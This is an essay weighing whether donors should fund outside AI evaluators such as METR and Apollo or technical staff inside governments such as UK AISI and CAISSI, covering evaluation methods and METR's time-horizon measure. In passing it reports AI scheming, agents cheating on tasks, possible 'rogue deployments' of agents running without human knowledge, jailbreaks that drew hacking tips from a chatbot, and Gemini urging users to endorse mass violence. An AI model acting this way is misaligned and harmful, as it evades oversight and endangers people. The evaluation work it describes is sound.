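# Funding outside AI evaluators or government technical staff: which buys more oversight?

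## Who tests advanced AI models for governments, and who pays

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models, called "frontier" models, evaluate them before release. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to do the same. Outside evaluators, which are part of neither the developer nor the government, also run such tests or review a developer's safety claims.

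Donors pay for some of this work. A donor who wants governments to understand and check frontier models can fund outside evaluators or help governments build in-house capacity, meaning their own technical staff, tools and computing power. Which option buys more oversight depends a lot on what an evaluation involves and who can do each part of it.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose officials worry that a new model could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how to turn such a worry into a test. The institute's staff map the steps that could lead from a model's answers to real harm, which they call risk modelling. If the danger lies with novices, the test questions should sound like a novice's, and the staff may take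 them straight from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps someone cause large-scale harm, so the evaluators choose a safer stand-in task and work with specialists to gather evidence that results on it indicate something about the real one.

Any competent group can build risk models for dangers that specialists discuss openly. But detailed risk models often draw on sensitive knowledge of hostile groups and their methods, which gives government bodies an advantage that a grant will not give outside evaluators.

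Next the evaluators need access to the model. They can start immediately if it is already on sale or if its developer has put its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online for anyone to download. For an unreleased model, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants a version that the developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off and train the model further, and regular conversations with the company's own testers. Only the developer can supply these things, and it can grant or refuse them to nonprofits and governments alike. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill. Compelling access takes a statute, which an evaluator cannot obtain for itself, however well funded it is.

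Then come the tests, cheapest first. UK AISI described a system of three tiers, which it called an ideal rather than settled practice:

- Light testing uses automated question sets and tasks. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, with checking and a report, takes one to two weeks.
- Standard testing follows if the light tests suggest a worrying jump in ability. Staff work by hand for one to two weeks, looking for prompts that draw more out of the model and for new ways around its safeguards.
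- Elevated testing takes several weeks. Specialists probe the model at length, which the field calls red teaming, and the evaluators may run an uplift study to see whether people do better at a task with the AI model than with existing tools such as internet search.

Evaluators at every tier face the problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester prompted it badly. UK AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be finding the upper limit of a model's abilities. Elicitation is harder when a release is imminent and testers have little time. The institute therefore designs and reviews its experiments, and drafts the report's structure, before it receives the model.

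Testing an AI model requires skilled people, computing power, and enough security to protect a company's unreleased product. It requires public authority only if the test draws on classified material. Scale AI, a private company that builds testing tools, has done this work for the US government. It developed a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, after officials chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as possibly dangerous.

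A score of 67% means little by itself. To interpret it, evaluators need a baseline, such as the score of an expert, a novice or an earlier model. They also need a threshold above which a result counts as alarming, preferably fixed beforehand. An outside evaluator can measure the baseline and propose a threshold, but whether the public should have to live with the risk below that threshold is a political question. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. UK AISI also thought the science too young for any independent evaluator, itself included, to certify a model as safe.

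The evaluators then report their findings, ideally to the developer before release. Others may see less, because an outside evaluator may have signed an agreement that lets the developer remove material, and a state body may withhold findings that touch on national security. Public reports can also come much later and only summarize the results. UK AISI's first public overview of its results, published in December 2025, covered two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

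Finally, somebody has to act on the findings. A developer can strengthen safeguards or postpone a release, whoever wrote the report. A government can also change what it buys, prepare for emergencies or change the law. The American centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), British ministers promised to examine how operators might report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to plan for emergencies involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but in Britain this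 is still a request. The Commons committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

Only this last step matters for a donor, so oversight here means information that can change a decision by a developer or a government. A confidential warning that leads a company to delay a model counts as oversight, even if the public never learns of it. A reassuring result also counts if a bad one would have led somebody to act differently. A careful, widely read study does not count if it reaches nobody who still has a decision to make.

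### Five organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Donations fund most of this work. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. It has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it makes significant use of those companies' models for free.

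Apollo Research has worked since 2023 on what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024, and its *About Apollo* records evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Apollo also advises governments. It started as a nonprofit funded by philanthropic grants, and in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. It now also offers Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents for dangerous behaviour.

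UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of a UK government department. According to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, it receives £66 million a year in public money and has more than 100 technical staff. These staff test models before and after release, brief officials in Britain and allied countries, and research ways to make AI systems safer. The institute also makes grants to outside researchers and releases some of its software for free, including Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations.

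The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had its present name, which uses the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government and to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It also leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It assesses foreign systems too, and in 2026 it examined two Chinese models with downloadable weights,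 DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The centre receives $10 million a year in federal money and has no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024 and funds it from the EU budget. Unlike the British and American bodies, it is backed by a statute, the EU's AI Act, which makes the Commission the supervisor of general-purpose AI models and lets it demand documents from their developers, evaluate the models and impose fines. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The office already buys some outside help through a contract with METR, which advises it on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

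### What the donor is choosing between

Donors fund evaluators, governments contract with them, and developers invite them to test models. These are separate arrangements, but people often confuse them, perhaps because METR has been involved in all three.

A donation pays salaries and leaves the evaluator fairly free to choose its questions. METR calls such funding crucial to its ability to pursue the research it thinks most promising. But a donation doesn't give the evaluator access to a developer, and no official has to read the results. With a government contract, at least an official has asked for the work and expects to receive it. Some arrangements are similar to contracts. Scale and CAISI worked under a research and development agreement, which lets a government and a private body do research jointly, and CAISI has signed another with OpenMined, a nonprofit. UK AISI's support for METR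 combines government and donor funding differently, because a government body is listed as a donor.

When a developer invites outside evaluators in, it sets the terms of their access, even though a donor may well be paying for their work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" within the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of access like an employee's. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

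A donor with a further sum to give, say $1 million, has to decide whether it would add more oversight as a grant to an outside evaluator, as support for in-house government capacity, or divided between them. Donors who help a government rarely give money directly to a ministry. More often they pay for training, help with recruitment, or secondments, which are temporary placements in government of people whose pay comes wholly or partly from another employer. In every case, the donation's value depends on how much it adds compared with the counterfactual, economists' term for what would have happened without the money. If another foundation would have paid for the same researcher at METR, or the treasury would have hired the same engineer a month later, the donation has added very little.

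Which option buys more oversight depends a good deal on whether outside testing is a substitute for government staff or a complement to them. It is a substitute if it replaces staff, as when a ministry reads METR's findings and decides it can manage with fewer testers of its own, and a complement if it makes staff more useful. One test is whether a sensible government would want more or fewer technical staff if outside evaluations became free and plentiful.

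The view that outside evaluators and government staff complement each other has political support in Washington. Budd (2026), a US senator writing in praise of CAISSI's research, urged the government to draw on both public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI. That opinion does not settle whether an official with a tight budget would treat outside work as a reason to hire or as an excuse not to. DualChem is more informative because it shows how the work was divided. Scale's work saved the government from having to assemble and check 600 questions, so to that extent it replaced staff work. Yet Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself. Fenkell also offered to build many more such tests, each of which would give officials more results to analyse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits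 around the world have adopted UK AISI's evaluation tools, so public spending on staff has also made outside evaluators more productive.

A single chemistry test is weak evidence for a general rule, but its result fits what we would expect from the steps of an evaluation. Engineers at METR and UK AISI can do much the same work when running tests, so paying for one reduces the need for the other. But a ministry needs its own staff to decide what a result means for national security or whether to change the law because of it, and more outside reports give those staff more to work with. A government that already receives good reports but has nobody able to judge them will gain almost nothing from another. If a government has many analysts but no way to test an unreleased model, an outside evaluator whom the developer trusts may help more than another analyst.

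Five criteria help to compare the options. Cost is the price of a given amount of useful work, including its management. Access covers which models an evaluator can test, how early, and how freely it can publish. Independence is the ability to reach an unwelcome finding without fear of the developer, the donor or the minister. Accountability means that someone must answer to the public for a judgement that turns out badly. Lasting competence is whether the government still has people who know what to ask about a new model after the grant has run out.

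## The case for funding outside evaluators

Supporters of outside evaluators make several independent arguments, so a donor can accept some and reject the rest. The arguments about hiring, infrastructure and shared results could, if they are sound, justify a government employing fewer people to run tests. The arguments about publication, elections and developers' trust show at most that a government with its own technical staff would also benefit from outside evaluators.

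### Hiring and money

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, made the argument about hiring in a fundraising post for METR on the Effective Altruism Forum. Part of METR's job is to assess developers' arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how a company trained a model and built its safeguards, so METR needs staff who keep up with the latest safety research. Such people could often work for an AI company instead, so METR has to compete with the pay there. Barnes called hiring the central constraint on METR's research and said that fundraising limited it "to some degree".

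Barnes was comparing METR with AI companies, not with the civil service. The comparison gives a donor reason to prefer METR to a ministry only if official pay scales stop the ministry from making similar offers. That is plausible in many countries, but UK AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, so pay scales evidently do not stop every government from hiring.

Supporters also believe that evaluators hire faster, because a nonprofit can make an offer without going through a public recruitment procedure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), between March and June it recruited researchers from leading doctoral programmes, made some of its infrastructure contractors full-time employees, and hired an experienced chief operating officer. METR credited this hiring to keen candidates and generous donors. Donations do help evaluators hire, then, though a ministry with the same money might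 have hired just as quickly.

Barnes's reasoning weakens the case for replacing officials with outside evaluators. If only people close to current research can follow a developer's safety argument, officials need some of the same expertise to tell whether METR has assessed that argument correctly. A ministry might reasonably leave the testing to METR, but it would still need staff with that expertise.

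A donor can also fund an evaluator directly. METR accepts donations through the platform every.org and can spend them on whatever it needs most. This is more convenient than helping a ministry indirectly, but it doesn't affect how many technical staff a government should employ.

It also doesn't settle whether METR needs the money. One reader of Barnes's post replied that METR does great work but is probably not the best choice for individual donors. METR had already won a grant from the Audacious Project, which suggested that it could raise money outside the effective altruism movement. Some foundations can give only or mainly to charities with the American tax status 501(c)(3). Individuals can also support 501(c)(4) organisations, which have more room to lobby, and the reader thought their money might go further there. The objection has since become stronger. METR announced in August 2026,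 according to its *Updates*, that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Another $1 million would add less than 2 percent.

METR says on its donation page that it keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy by relying on a wide range of donors. Presumably, an evaluator with many donors can risk annoying any one of them. If so, a new donor makes the evaluator more independent even when an existing donor would have covered the same salary. It is hard to say how much more, and each extra donor must add less as the list grows.

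### Scale's argument about infrastructure

Scale AI made the most direct case for replacing government testing with outside testing. In February 2025 it announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to develop tests together. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models once and choose to share the results with a network of government institutes in ten countries. Scale AI argued that without efficient outside testing, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, "a costly and time-consuming project" that was unlikely to meet the growing demand.

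Scale sells testing, and in the same announcement it promised more details to companies that wanted to buy. It was in effect telling governments that they would do better to rely on its product than to build a rival. Its commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, but governments would want cost estimates for both options, and Scale offered none.

The argument also applies better to the AI market as a whole than to frontier models. A government laboratory would struggle to test every developer's products, and a shared commercial service could well be cheaper. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a public body can test those without keeping up with the rest of the market.

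Scale's plan would have replaced less of the government's work than its language suggests. Officials were to help create the tests while independent organisations ran them, so the government would still have needed people who knew what to measure. Developers could also choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a ministry that dismissed its testers and relied on this service would have seen only what companies agreed to share.

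### A measurement that any government can use

When an evaluator publishes a result, nobody can stop a government from using it, and one government's use leaves no less for the others. Economists call this a public good and expect such goods to be underfunded, because each potential buyer is tempted to wait for someone else to pay. A donor who pays for one good measurement therefore serves every government, including those that could never afford a testing body.

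The best-known example is METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Agents often have the skill for each step of a job but fail to carry out many steps in a row. METR found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and staff check whether it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

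p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The "time horizon", h, is the task length at which METR would expect the agent to succeed half the time. METR also reports a stricter horizon at 80% success, which is always shorter.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, even those near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

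In 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but by May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

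The update also covers tasks that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier. There are few of these judgement tasks, and most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, so the evidence for the latest time horizons is weaker than it was for the early ones.

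METR publishes its analysis code and data, and outsiders have used them to check its work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount, and found that it does not hold for short tasks. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon can grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in those times as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

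Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to what people infer from the chart. Naam compared extrapolations from it with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. An official who took "a working week" to describe what AI can do in an ordinary office, a reading METR itself warns against, would be badly misled. The measurement is free, but a government needs somebody who knows what it leaves out, so in this respect METR's work makes technical officials more useful.

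Governments have seen the chart. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review supported by many governments. METR has also shared its expertise with officials in other ways, including through a contract with the EU AI Office. At least one government unit uses Hawk, a free platform that METR built for running large-scale evaluations. But none of this shows that an official made a different decision because of a time horizon, so the measurement's contribution to oversight is still uncertain.

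A government that relied on METR alone would also lack information about some models. METR says it has limited capacity and cannot promise to cover every important model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. A minister can order government staff to test a particular model by a set date, but can only ask METR to do so.

Public bodies also produce public goods. For example, METR's January revision used UK AISI's Inspect framework. The argument from public goods is therefore an argument against duplication. If METR measures task length well, ten governments do not need ten teams to repeat the work, and each could employ fewer testers or give them other work. The same would be true if UK AISI measured task length and METR read the results.

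### Publication, elections and trust

An outside evaluator does not need a minister's permission to publish. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. A testing body inside a ministry may have to wait for clearance, and a government that has just praised a company, or wants it to build a data centre, has a reason to delay bad news about that company. Legislators and journalists can read METR's results without waiting for the government to release its own.

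METR is freest to publish when it tests public models with its own tasks. When it relies on a developer's confidential information, the developer may restrict what it publishes, as a minister could with government staff. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The argument supports having outside evaluators, but it gives a government no reason to cut its own staff, because METR's freedom to publish doesn't depend on how many testers the government employs.

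A new government can rename a testing body, change its purpose or neglect it. A nonprofit's staff and budget do not depend on an election, so it can preserve knowledge through a hostile administration and offer it to the next one. METR, for example, then called ARC Evals, advised the Biden administration on AI accountability in June 2023. In 2024 it commented on draft guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute and on a proposed rule about reporting to the Commerce Department. In March 2025 it sent the Trump White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and in September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about incidents involving AI agents. Over the same period the Commerce Department's centre changed its name twice.

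Still, the centre survived the change of president and continues to test models. METR has been independent only since 2023, too short a time to conclude that nonprofits outlast governments. Donors also lose interest, and evaluators can change their purpose without an election, as Apollo did when it went from nonprofit to company. Turnover is a reason to have expertise in more than one place, since a donor and a president are unlikely to change their minds at the same time. This supports adding outside evaluators to public staff. If they replaced the staff, a new government that wanted to test models would have nobody of its own to use METR's knowledge.

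Developers may also trust an evaluator with information they would keep from a regulator, because an evaluator cannot fine them or write new rules. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using incident reports that companies had shared with it privately. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Any government would want to know this, and publishing the report made it available to all of them at once.

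METR's success does not show that the companies' trust depended on its lack of power. Showing that would require a case in which the same companies refused to give a public body the same information. The companies may also have cooperated partly because they expected regulation and hoped that voluntary openness would soften it. If so, a government that gave up its technical staff because METR had such good access would weaken one of the companies' reasons for granting that access.

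## The case for building technical staff inside government

A state can stop a release, write binding rules, compare test results with secret intelligence and make a company hand over documents. An outside evaluator can discover a danger and publish it, but cannot order anyone to act on it. Supporters of in-house capacity add that officials can brief a minister at a day's notice, and that what they learn stays in the institution after a donor has moved on. State power is the stronger argument in principle, but most of the evidence concerns these practical advantages, because UK AISI, the best-developed government institute, has no legal power over developers.

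### State power and the people who use it

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from UK AISI to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The administration later dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

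No donation could give METR that much influence over who sees a model, but UK AISI didn't have it either. Being part of a government helps much less when that government cannot compel the company.

These powers belong to ministers and regulators, but using them takes technical knowledge. A regulator that demands training records has to know which records exist and notice when the reply leaves out an important test. It may not need its own engineers for this, since METR could advise it on what to demand and help check the reply. But METR works with companies by consent, and it might hesitate to help a regulator compel them to hand over what they now share voluntarily.

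The EU gave its AI Office legal authority over frontier models before the office had the staff to use it. The office's enforcement powers were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a philanthropic fund judged that the office had a mandate to enforce standards on manipulative AI but lacked the capacity to do it. The fund responded with $700,000 for two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Apart Research, to develop and run the tests. So outsiders can fill a shortage of testers fairly quickly, even for a regulator with strong powers.

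Outside evaluators cannot fill every gap. *Building the Foundations for AI*, a Tech Talent Project memo urging donors to help governments recruit technologists, says that "Government cannot contract for accountability". Officials without technical knowledge struggle to judge the tools companies try to sell them and have little basis for choosing between suppliers. This is a good reason for governments to employ people who can judge evaluations, but a weaker reason to employ people who run them.

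Access to secret information might also justify employing testers in government, since it helps state evaluators model threats. But governments also give security clearances to contractors, and not all staff at a public institute have one. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, some roles require no vetting. The standard clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more. A researcher who has just moved to Britain may therefore work for the institute without access to secret information.

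### Dean Ball's argument for the American institute

Dean Ball, an American policy writer who is wary of most AI regulation, argued in early 2025 for keeping the US AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing centre was then called, and increasing its funding. His essay, Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, responded to a memo from the first day of the second Trump administration. In it, the White House's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are mostly recent hires. Nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary. The office later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived.

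Ball starts by claiming that measuring risks such as engineered diseases and large cyberattacks is obviously a government function. He answers critics who call these risks science fiction by citing the developers' own documents. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. The critics must therefore believe that both companies were wrong or lying, and Ball thinks they should explain why.

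The institute already had talented staff and agreements to test models before release. Ball also saw no point in abolishing it, because the government would then have to build the same thing again.

The practical argument is more convincing than the claim about the role of government. A government can have a duty to understand a risk without employing the people who measure it, just as it can be responsible for roads without employing the people who build them. The cost of rebuilding is a good reason to keep a working institute, but it is a less useful consideration for a country that has none and is deciding whether to hire testers or pay METR.

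Ball also sees the institute's lack of regulatory power as an advantage, because it eases most of his worries about government overreach. This is almost the opposite of the argument from state power. Ball wants the government to understand frontier models, including those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and to discuss their implications, while leaving open what it should do about them. A donor who accepts only Ball's reasoning would pay for knowledgeable officials and wouldn't need to campaign for new laws.

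Under Ball's plan, a larger institute would create more work for outside evaluators. Ball imagines a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system for health records. The state regulator tells the hospital to do a good job and write a report, but neither the regulator nor the hospital can say what a good job is. To improve measurement, Ball suggests that the institute could release free tools for building tests, publish guidance and perhaps fund tests for particular industries. Private organisations might then produce most of the tests. One reader of the essay preferred a narrower institute, with existing regulators paying evaluators directly except in industries critical to national security.

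The episode that prompted the essay also counts against relying on government staff. A single memo could have left the institute without staff within weeks, and METR's donors could not have stopped it.

### How Britain built its institute

UK AISI grew out of a meeting at Downing Street in 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute that November. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments had to develop their own technical expertise to act responsibly on advanced AI.

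The institute hired quickly. Three months later, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that 23 technical researchers had joined and that the institute wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led a safety team, and Chris Summerfield came from Oxford. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

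AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British civil service rules would normally have made this pace impossible, because the law generally requires fair and open competition for government jobs. But the commission can grant exceptions, and for UK AISI it tried out "class approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people for specified kinds of role without seeking permission for each one. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the commission monitored the results. It then increased the institute's allowance and offered the method to other public bodies.

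The institute also got around ordinary pay scales by adding a "technical talent allowance" to base salaries. Staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, and the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary to their pensions. In 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000 (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*). The salary for the institute's director was only £100,000 to £162,500 (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*). Even so, The Star reported that many staff had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

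The claim that expertise accumulates inside government is only partly true of people, because those who join temporarily then leave. The institute's careers page now lists Irving as a former chief scientist and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director, and in May 2026 the institute had an interim director. The exceptions that made fast hiring possible are meant for filling specialist posts for a fixed period.

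Government technical staff leave behind work that their successors can use. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes test suites that took thousands of hours to build and that staff can rerun on each new model. A new researcher inherits those tests, the results for older models, and working relationships with the intelligence agencies. METR, an outside evaluator, also accumulates tests and past results, but the relationships are harder to reproduce outside government.

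Some American experts doubt that governments should try to keep so many specialists permanently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that employing hundreds of them at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that federal pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. The people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government, and that knowledge changes quickly. The institute therefore recommends ways to bring outside experts into government during an emergency. This needs preparation, however, and somebody in government has to know whom to call and what to ask them. Britain has shown that a government can pay well enough to attract 100 good people, but it is still unknown whether it can keep them for a decade.

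### What UK AISI has changed

UK AISI tested 16 models in its first year and more than 30 by the end of 2025. The Star reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. One of the institute's teams broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

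These measure activity, but a donor needs to know what anyone did differently as a result. The evidence about developers is good but comes mostly from people with an interest in the answer. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, writes that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* goes further and credits the institute's work with helping companies make deployment decisions, but it names no release that a company delayed or cancelled.

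Repairs to safeguards count as oversight, but outside evaluators can prompt them too. According to Founders Pledge, FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI, so it also has an interest in the story. Still, developers seem to fix embarrassing flaws whether or not a government employee found them.

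The evidence about ministers is more distinctive. On November 29, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham received a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) about the growing risks of AI. He quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development.

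Burnham then announced a cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister would chair, and called for an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The agreement would rest on four principles:

- Humans can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
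- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute's influence is hard to separate from the other influences on Downing Street that month. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, and he told the committee that his intervention came from those conversations, from other leaders and from UK AISI. More AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported in November than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that the principles resembled those in a report Byrne's committee had published two weeks earlier.

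Judging by the sequence of events, I think the letter influenced the timing and strength of the announcement more than its direction.

 

No outside evaluator has an obvious equivalent. METR's president can send testimony to a Senate committee, but a prime minister is unlikely to base a statement to Parliament on a letter received from METR the day before. Ministers can also give the institute's staff formal roles. Leung advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI while she was the institute's technology chief. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

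Burnham's use of the advice also suggests that in-house staff do not crowd out other testers. The prime minister had more than 100 technical staff and still asked for more outside checking. He told the committee that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, and he offered UK AISI's help with evaluations.

But he was only asking. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would give it more power and independence. Two years later, the institute still relied on the companies' goodwill. UK AISI is therefore good evidence that in-house staff can inform a government, but it doesn't yet show what they could do with legal powers.

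### How a donor can pay for government expertise

A donor who wants another engineer at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre cannot simply pay that engineer's salary. Section 209 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for a private source to pay or supplement the salary of executive branch employees for their government work, and for the employees to accept the money. The rule is meant to ensure that officials serve only one employer. It does not cover people who serve without government pay, or "special government employees", whom an agency appoints to work no more than 130 days in a year. Both groups still face conflict-of-interest rules.

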